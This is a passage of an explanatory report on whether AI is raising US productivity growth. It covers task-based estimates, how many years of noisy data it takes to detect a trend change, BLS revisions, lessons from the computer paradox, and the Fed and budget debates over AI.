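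Experiments also tend to use tasks and people that suit AI. Merali screened out about 90% of applicants, had the rest practice with their model, and doubled the pay for good work. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and came with clear instructions, whereas an employee on a project lasting months has to work out what is needed and get colleagues to agree. Anthropic's data have a similar bias. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, but the calculation applies the same saving whenever anyone in the economy does that kind of task. Acemoglu allowed for this by assuming smaller savings on tasks where success is hard to define, which reduced his estimate from 0.66% to 0.53%.

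Some experimental limits can instead make experiments understate the time AI saves. Merali found only a small and statistically insignificant gain in speed on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But participants had only a chat window, and the models couldn't operate the software themselves. AI agents now can, so this result is weak evidence of how much time they save.

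### What the calculation leaves out

Hulten's theorem weights each task by what people already spend on it, so a task that nobody does yet has a weight of zero. For example, a small manufacturer might never have paid to translate its manuals into thirty languages. If AI makes that cheap and the firm finds customers in new countries, output rises, but a calculation based on existing translation work leaves out the gain.

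The method also assumes that firms don't change how they organize work. Anthropic points out that the largest gains from earlier technologies came from reorganizing production, as when factories gave each machine its own motor. Worker surveys miss the hours saved when a firm automates a task completely and lets the staff go, because those workers are no longer there to report them. A calculation based on faster human work also can't describe an economy in which AI replaces most workers and firms can add labor by buying computers.

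Faster research could matter more than any of these. If new ideas normally raise TFP by 1% a year and AI speeds up their arrival by a fifth, the extra 0.2 percentage points a year would add up to about 2% over a decade, three times Acemoglu's estimate. Merali suggests for this reason that even 19.9% may be too low. But a discovery raises output only after someone has turned it into a product, and a new drug or material can need years of testing and new factories. Much of the gain from research that AI speeds up today could therefore arrive after the ten years these forecasts cover.

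## Telling a lasting change in growth from noise

Estimates based on AI's effects on individual tasks imply that it could add from less than 0.1 to almost two percentage points a year to productivity growth. Official figures could confirm an effect near the top of that range within a few years. But productivity growth varies so much from year to year for other reasons that they could not confirm an effect near the bottom within a lifetime.

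### How long a change takes to detect

Averaging over several years cancels out some of the variation. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of s percentage points around its trend, the average of n years has a standard error of s / √n. A rise of d points in the trend is two standard errors above the old trend once

n = (2s / d)²

If s is 1.5, a one-point rise in growth takes nine years to detect. If growth jumps from 2% to 10%, d is 8 and the formula gives about seven weeks, so the first annual figure is enough to detect the change.

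The assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points is close to the real value. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a table in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's online database, gives the BLS index of output per hour for 1987 to 2024. The standard deviation of its 37 yearly growth rates is 1.45 points, which makes the detection time about 8.5 years. Excluding 2020–2022, when growth went from 5.5% to −1.6%, lowers the standard deviation to 1.24 points and the detection time to about six years.

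After 8.5 years, the measured average has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because noise is as likely to push it below the true trend as above it. Reaching an 80% chance takes twice as long. The table uses the standard deviation of 1.45 points and an old trend of 2%.

| New trend | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 850 | 1,700 |
| 2.5% | 34 | 68 |
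| 3% | 8.5 | 17 |
| 4% | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |

Workers' reported time savings imply that AI added about 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth in the past year. If AI kept adding that much each year, it would take about 53 years of annual data to have a 50% chance of detecting the increase in growth.

### What the simple calculation leaves out

The formula treats the old trend as known, but economists have to estimate it from equally noisy data. If the baseline is the average of the 12 years from 2007 to 2019, detecting a one-point rise takes about 28 years instead of 8.5. A longer baseline reduces this problem, but it may mix periods that had different trends.

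Past changes in trend also make the noise look larger than it is. Growth averaged 1.6% a year in 1988–1995, 3.0% in 1996–2005 and 1.5% in 2006–2019. The standard deviation around those three averages is only about 1.1 points, and a one-point rise takes about five years to detect. But this calculation relies on hindsight, because nobody knew in 1996 that a faster period had begun.

The formula also assumes that one year's growth is unrelated to the next year's. In the BLS data, the correlation between neighboring years is about 0.25, partly because of those changes in trend. If the correlation were a permanent feature of the noise, the detection time would rise from 8.5 years to about 14.

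A single extreme year can also mislead. Growth of 5.5% in 2020 was about 2.4 standard deviations above average, so it would have passed the test by itself. But that growth came mainly from job losses, which raised the average skills of those still working, and technology contributed little. A year of 10% growth would be much harder to explain this way, though researchers might still need to rule out a deep enough disruption.

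### Whether the trend has already changed

Productivity in nonfarm business, a slightly broader sector than the one in the annual index, has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, according to the BLS. That is 0.8 percentage points faster than in the previous business cycle. Over not quite seven years, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors if the earlier trend was exactly 1.5%, or 1.1 if the uncertainty in the earlier average is included, and neither is enough to pass the test. The recent rate is also barely above the 2.2% average since 1947.

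However, the long-run average may be the wrong comparison. *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026) describes American productivity as alternating between long periods of fast and slow growth. It grew by around 3% a year from the end of the Second World War to the early 1970s and again from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and by around 1.5% a year at other times. On that view, growth has rarely been close to its long-run average, and the recent rate of 2.3% is about halfway between the fast and slow rates.

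Some economists estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of fast productivity growth. Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, reports that its staff put this probability at 25% for the first quarter of 2026 (*How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of*, 2026). Later data should have changed the estimate only slightly. Suppose yearly growth averages 3% in fast periods and 1.5% in slow ones, with a standard deviation of 1.45 points in both. Growth of 2.4%, the figure for the year to the third quarter, is then only about 1.1 times as likely in a fast period as in a slow one, so it would raise the probability from 25% to about 27%.

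Williams, who heads the New York Fed, calls the slow discovery of such changes "the recognition problem." In the 1970s, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of trend growth only gradually, then cut it sharply in 1979, years after productivity had slowed. Professional forecasters also took several years to recognize the acceleration of the mid-1990s and the slowdown of the mid-2000s.

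They were not necessarily careless. Williams shows that a simple statistical rule, the Kalman filter, produces estimates much like theirs. After each new figure, the rule changes the estimated trend by a fraction K of the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (latest growth − old estimate)

Suppose K is 0.1 for yearly data, and growth rises permanently from 1.5% to 3%. The estimated trend reaches about 2.1% after five years and 2.5% after ten. With a larger K, the estimate would reflect the change sooner, but more ordinary swings would also look like booms.

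### How revisions change the evidence

All of these tests use the published figures as if they were final, but BLS revises them. BLS first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, then raised this to 4.9% on December 8. It raised its estimate of output growth by 1.2 points and lowered its estimate of growth in hours by 0.1 points. In the revised data, hours did not change during the quarter, so the whole 4.9% came from higher output.

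The output data came from BEA, which had just raised its estimate of GDP growth, partly because of new data on software prices. So some of the extra productivity growth probably reflects lower price estimates rather than newly discovered sales.

The revision matters much less over a longer period. An extra 1.3 points at an annual rate makes output per hour about 0.3% higher, which adds 0.05 points to average yearly growth since 2019.

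Revisions can also lower estimates of productivity growth. In early March 2026, BLS estimated that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 2.8% in the last quarter of 2025. By the end of that month the estimate was 1.8%, and in May it was 1.6%. Growth that might have looked like a sign of AI's impact was therefore revised down by more than a third within three months.

A single release also contains several growth rates. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose 2.4% in nonfarm business, rose 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and fell 0.1% in manufacturing. The December revision changed manufacturing's third-quarter figure from a 0.3% gain to a 0.5% decline, at annual rates. A claim about AI's impact should name the sector and the date of the estimate, and preferably rest on several years of growth.

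### How the computer paradox ended

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This puzzle became known as the productivity paradox. It lasted until 2000, when Solow said that computers had finally become visible in those statistics.

Productivity growth did speed up in the late 1990s. In the current version of the BLS index, it averaged 1.6% a year in the eight years after 1987, then reached 3.4% in 1998 and 3.9% in 1999. Growth-accounting studies put the acceleration at between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points a year. They attributed 0.4 to 0.6 points of it to workers having more computers, software and communications equipment, and some of the rest to faster progress in making those products.

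Statisticians also changed how they measured GDP. Until 1999, BEA treated the software a company bought as a running cost, so the purchase did not by itself add to GDP. BEA then began to count it as investment, which raised measured growth because software spending was rising quickly. It also extended quality-adjusted price indexes from computers to semiconductors and some software, raising measured growth further.

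Not every new method raised measured growth. Chaining, which BEA adopted in 1996, lowered it for the most recent years because the old base-year prices had overvalued computers. The resolution of the productivity paradox would have been much less convincing if it had depended on accounting changes alone.

AI may be going through something similar, since the accounts leave out much of what companies spend on retraining and reorganization, the investment behind the J-curve. But the computer paradox is a poor guide to timing, because the date depends on where the count starts. Thirteen years from ChatGPT's release is 2035, while 13 years from the first commercial uses of machine learning has already passed. Solow's remark also came decades after companies started using computers.

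Policymakers who waited for the detection test to confirm a change in growth would have acted after the change had largely passed. With a baseline of 1.6% and a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points, the test doesn't detect the boom that began in 1996 until 2001, four years before it ended. It doesn't detect the slowdown that began in 2006 until 2012.

### The Fed's judgment in the 1990s

Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, did not wait for proof that the change in growth would last. Gulf Times recounts that he believed new technology would let the economy grow faster without causing inflation, and used this argument to keep interest rates down. Productivity did grow quickly, so people now cite his decision as a model for responding to AI.

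Musalem's account of the same decision offers less support for low rates. The Fed did not raise rates while the economy grew faster than officials had thought sustainable, but it did not cut them because of productivity either. Its main rate stayed above 5% while underlying inflation fell from about 3% toward 2%. It cut rates in 1998 in response to a financial crisis that had spread from Asia to Russia and Brazil, and it began raising them again within a year.

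Other forces also helped Greenspan keep inflation low in the 1990s. Government finances were improving, military spending had fallen after the Cold War, trade was expanding, and a recession in Asia had made commodities cheaper. Musalem points out that these forces are now absent or reversed. It is therefore hard to know how much faster productivity growth contributed to that low inflation, and how much a similar productivity boom would help a central bank now.

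Musalem gives the 1970s as the opposite example, when the Fed overestimated productivity growth and let inflation take hold. Bringing inflation back down required very high interest rates and a severe recession.

### What to watch before growth settles the question

Other data can shorten the wait by showing whether AI is passing through the stages that should come before a productivity boom. In July 2026, Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board published a list of public indicators, ordered by when they expect a general-purpose technology to affect each one. AI first becomes more capable and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and finally productivity and jobs change. The table lists the main indicators and the change in each that would suggest progress toward broad gains.

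| Indicator | Movement to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability and cost** | | |
| METR's time horizons | Longer horizons, including on work outside software | They measure what AI can do, not whether using it pays |
| Price of AI chips per unit of computing | Continued decline | Chips are only one of the costs |
| Korean export prices of memory chips | Decline as supply expands | A decline could also mean that demand has collapsed |
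| **Investment and adoption** | | |
| Capital spending of large technology companies | Continued growth, followed by productivity gains | It includes warehouses and leaves out leased data centers |
| Data center construction and investment in computers | Growth in both | The computer figures include ordinary office machines |
| American semiconductor production | Growth alongside capital spending | It includes chips that have nothing to do with AI |
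| Share of firms using AI, from the Census Bureau | Growth among firms of all sizes | A firm counts as a user even if it uses AI very little |
| **Productivity and jobs** | | |
| Productivity by AI exposure of the sector | A widening gap between high and low exposure | The sectors may already have had different trends |
| Unemployment and participation of people aged 20–24 and 25–54 | A lasting change in the gap between the age groups | Young people's job prospects also vary with the business cycle |
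| Layoffs and job openings in the information sector | A lasting change that other exposed sectors share | Companies may also be reversing earlier overhiring |

The price of using AI would be an obvious addition, but Soto and colleagues publish no series for it. Companies negotiate prices in private contracts, and a better model can cost more per token yet use fewer tokens to finish a task. Memory affects the cost of AI because it has become a bottleneck. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's main type of memory chip, so Korean export prices are a useful substitute for a global memory price.

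Soto and colleagues name three developments that might mark a shift from building AI to broad economic change: a sustained change in the job market for exposed groups, productivity gains that accompany capital spending, and a widening productivity gap between exposed and less exposed sectors. In July they saw little sign of these and concluded that the economy was still in the buildout phase.

The first stage has moved faster than they expected. They wrote that AI could complete tasks as long as a full working week "within years" if the trend continued, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached that level by November. The length of software tasks AI can complete is therefore no longer useful as an early warning, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about cost, adoption and what firms do with the time they save.

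A slowdown in investment is harder to interpret than a rise. Companies might have built enough data centers, expect lower profits, or find it harder to borrow. If capital spending keeps rising while construction levels off, the cause could be a shortage of suitable sites and equipment, or a move from buildings to software. Productivity figures for AI companies' customers would help distinguish a mature technology from a failed investment boom.

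Job figures can also mislead. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects young workers mainly through reduced hiring rather than layoffs, so layoff figures alone would not show the effect. If productivity rises because companies hire less, hours fall while output stays the same, as in Luck's account of the years since 2022. Rising output in the sectors that use AI most would be better evidence of broad gains.

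Watching many series raises the risk of false alarms. If twelve unrelated indicators each have a 5% chance of moving noticeably by chance alone, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. Several indicators changing in the expected order is much stronger evidence than a change in any one of them, especially if the analyst wrote down in advance how large a change would count.

### The cost to the budget of being wrong

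Governments have to forecast growth long before the data can show whether a change is lasting. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) added an allowance for AI to its productivity forecast for the first time in February 2026, according to Luck's article for CSIS. Slow growth in the labor supply partly offset that allowance in the CBO's GDP forecast.

The Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* puts the total projected deficit for 2027–2036 at $24.4 trillion. Each 0.1-point difference in productivity growth would change that deficit by $300 billion, or a little over 1%. If the effect is proportional, the difference between the recent growth rate of 2.3% and the previous cycle's 1.5% would change the deficit by about $2.4 trillion.

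That is close to Luck's $2.2 trillion for a full reversal of the slowdown in labor growth. He calculates that the extra borrowing will be about $1.1 trillion if only half of the slowdown reverses. These figures assume that his explanation of the productivity pickup is right. If AI instead raises growth by more than the CBO expects, borrowing will be lower than projected.

Detecting a difference of 0.1 points in annual data would take 850 years, according to the table of detection times. Budget forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment about AI, but they can publish deficit projections for several growth rates, and Congress can avoid committing money that will be available only if growth reaches the highest of those rates.

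### The debate over interest rates

The Fed faces the same uncertainty with less time to decide. Faster productivity growth holds down the cost of labor per unit of output, which BLS calls unit labor cost. Its growth is roughly

growth in unit labor cost = growth in hourly pay − growth in labor productivity

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 4.2% and productivity 2.4%, so unit labor costs rose 1.8%. If productivity had grown by only 1.5%, the same pay increases would have raised unit labor costs by about 2.7%. The first figure is below the Fed's 2% inflation target and the second is above it, so it matters whether the higher productivity growth will last.

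Before Kevin Warsh became Fed chair, he wrote that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force," according to Gulf Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a chair open to an early call like Greenspan's, and expected AI to begin affecting productivity in the first half of 2026. The official figures at first showed little sign of this. Musalem cites annualized productivity growth of 0.8% for the first quarter, and BLS reported 1.4% for the second, before growth jumped in the third.

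Musalem argues against cutting interest rates in anticipation of AI's benefits. Investors already expect those benefits, so share prices have risen, and spending on data centers has increased demand for electricity and memory chips. All of this raises demand before AI has raised supply. If the Fed keeps rates high and productivity then speeds up, it can cut them then. If it cuts first and the gains never come, inflation may stay high and people may stop believing the Fed will control it.

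The opposite mistake, setting rates too high, also does harm. Bessent said it would have been easy for Greenspan to "kill the internet boom" by raising rates too much. High rates could discourage the investment that firms need to benefit from AI, and put people out of work to lower inflation that was about to fall anyway.

Even if an AI boom were certain, the right level of interest rates would depend on whether it lasts and how soon people recognize that. Musalem and Williams explain that a lasting rise in productivity growth leads people to expect higher incomes and firms to expect higher returns, so they want to borrow and invest more, which pushes interest rates up in the long run. A temporary rise mostly cuts costs, so it is a better argument for lower rates. Williams adds that if people are slow to recognize a lasting boom, the economy will at first behave as if the boom were temporary,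 with lower inflation and a delayed rise in rates.

By November 2026, Fed officials were publicly disagreeing about AI's economic effects. Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026) reported that Warsh said in a speech that AI might speed up the discovery of new ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. He also warned of job losses and a possible fall in share prices, but did not mention inflation, which many of his colleagues blamed partly on data centers. Many Fed officials had signaled support for further rate increases. EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026) reported that the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said AI investment was adding to inflation and that the timing and size of the productivity gains were uncertain.

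Warsh has also asked outsiders for advice. *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026) describes a task force on jobs and productivity co-led by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its members include Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-link estimates, who is on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. Andreessen expects AI's economic effects to disappoint both optimists and pessimists, because regulation and weak competition slow change in health care, education and housing.

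Executives at the same event described much larger gains. Max Levchin, who runs the payments company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive. The head of Providence, a nonprofit health system, said AI transcription saved some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. This suggests AI can help even in a heavily regulated industry, but the headline productivity figure excludes nonprofit hospitals. The task force is due to make its recommendations by the end of 2026, though Warsh has said some of the Fed's five task forces may be late.

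### A proposal for better data

Better data could reduce the cost of these mistakes more cheaply than waiting for a longer run of growth figures. In June 2026, Senators Mark Kelly, Jim Banks and Todd Young introduced the AI DATA Act, a bill to improve federal statistics on AI and work. Senator Todd Young's *Young, Kelly, Banks Introduce Bill to Track, Inform AI's Impact* (2026) lists its main provisions:

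- BLS would modernize its surveys of job openings and turnover, of how people spend their time, and of individuals' careers over many years.
- The Census Bureau would ask businesses about AI adoption and its effects on their workers every quarter for ten years.
- The Departments of Labor and Commerce would publish a yearly report on AI and the workforce, also for ten years.

Asking the same questions for ten years would be valuable because estimates of how many firms use AI now differ so much between the Census Bureau and other surveys. The time-use survey could help show whether workers spend the hours AI saves on more work or more leisure. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of BLS, says in Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact* that the country spends billions on AI and almost nothing on measuring its effects.

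However, the provisions focus on jobs and adoption. They would do little to fix the price indexes for software and AI services or to record what firms spend on reorganizing their work, though similar changes in measurement helped resolve the computer paradox.

The U.S. Senate referred the *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026) to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the bill had apparently gone no further by August. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
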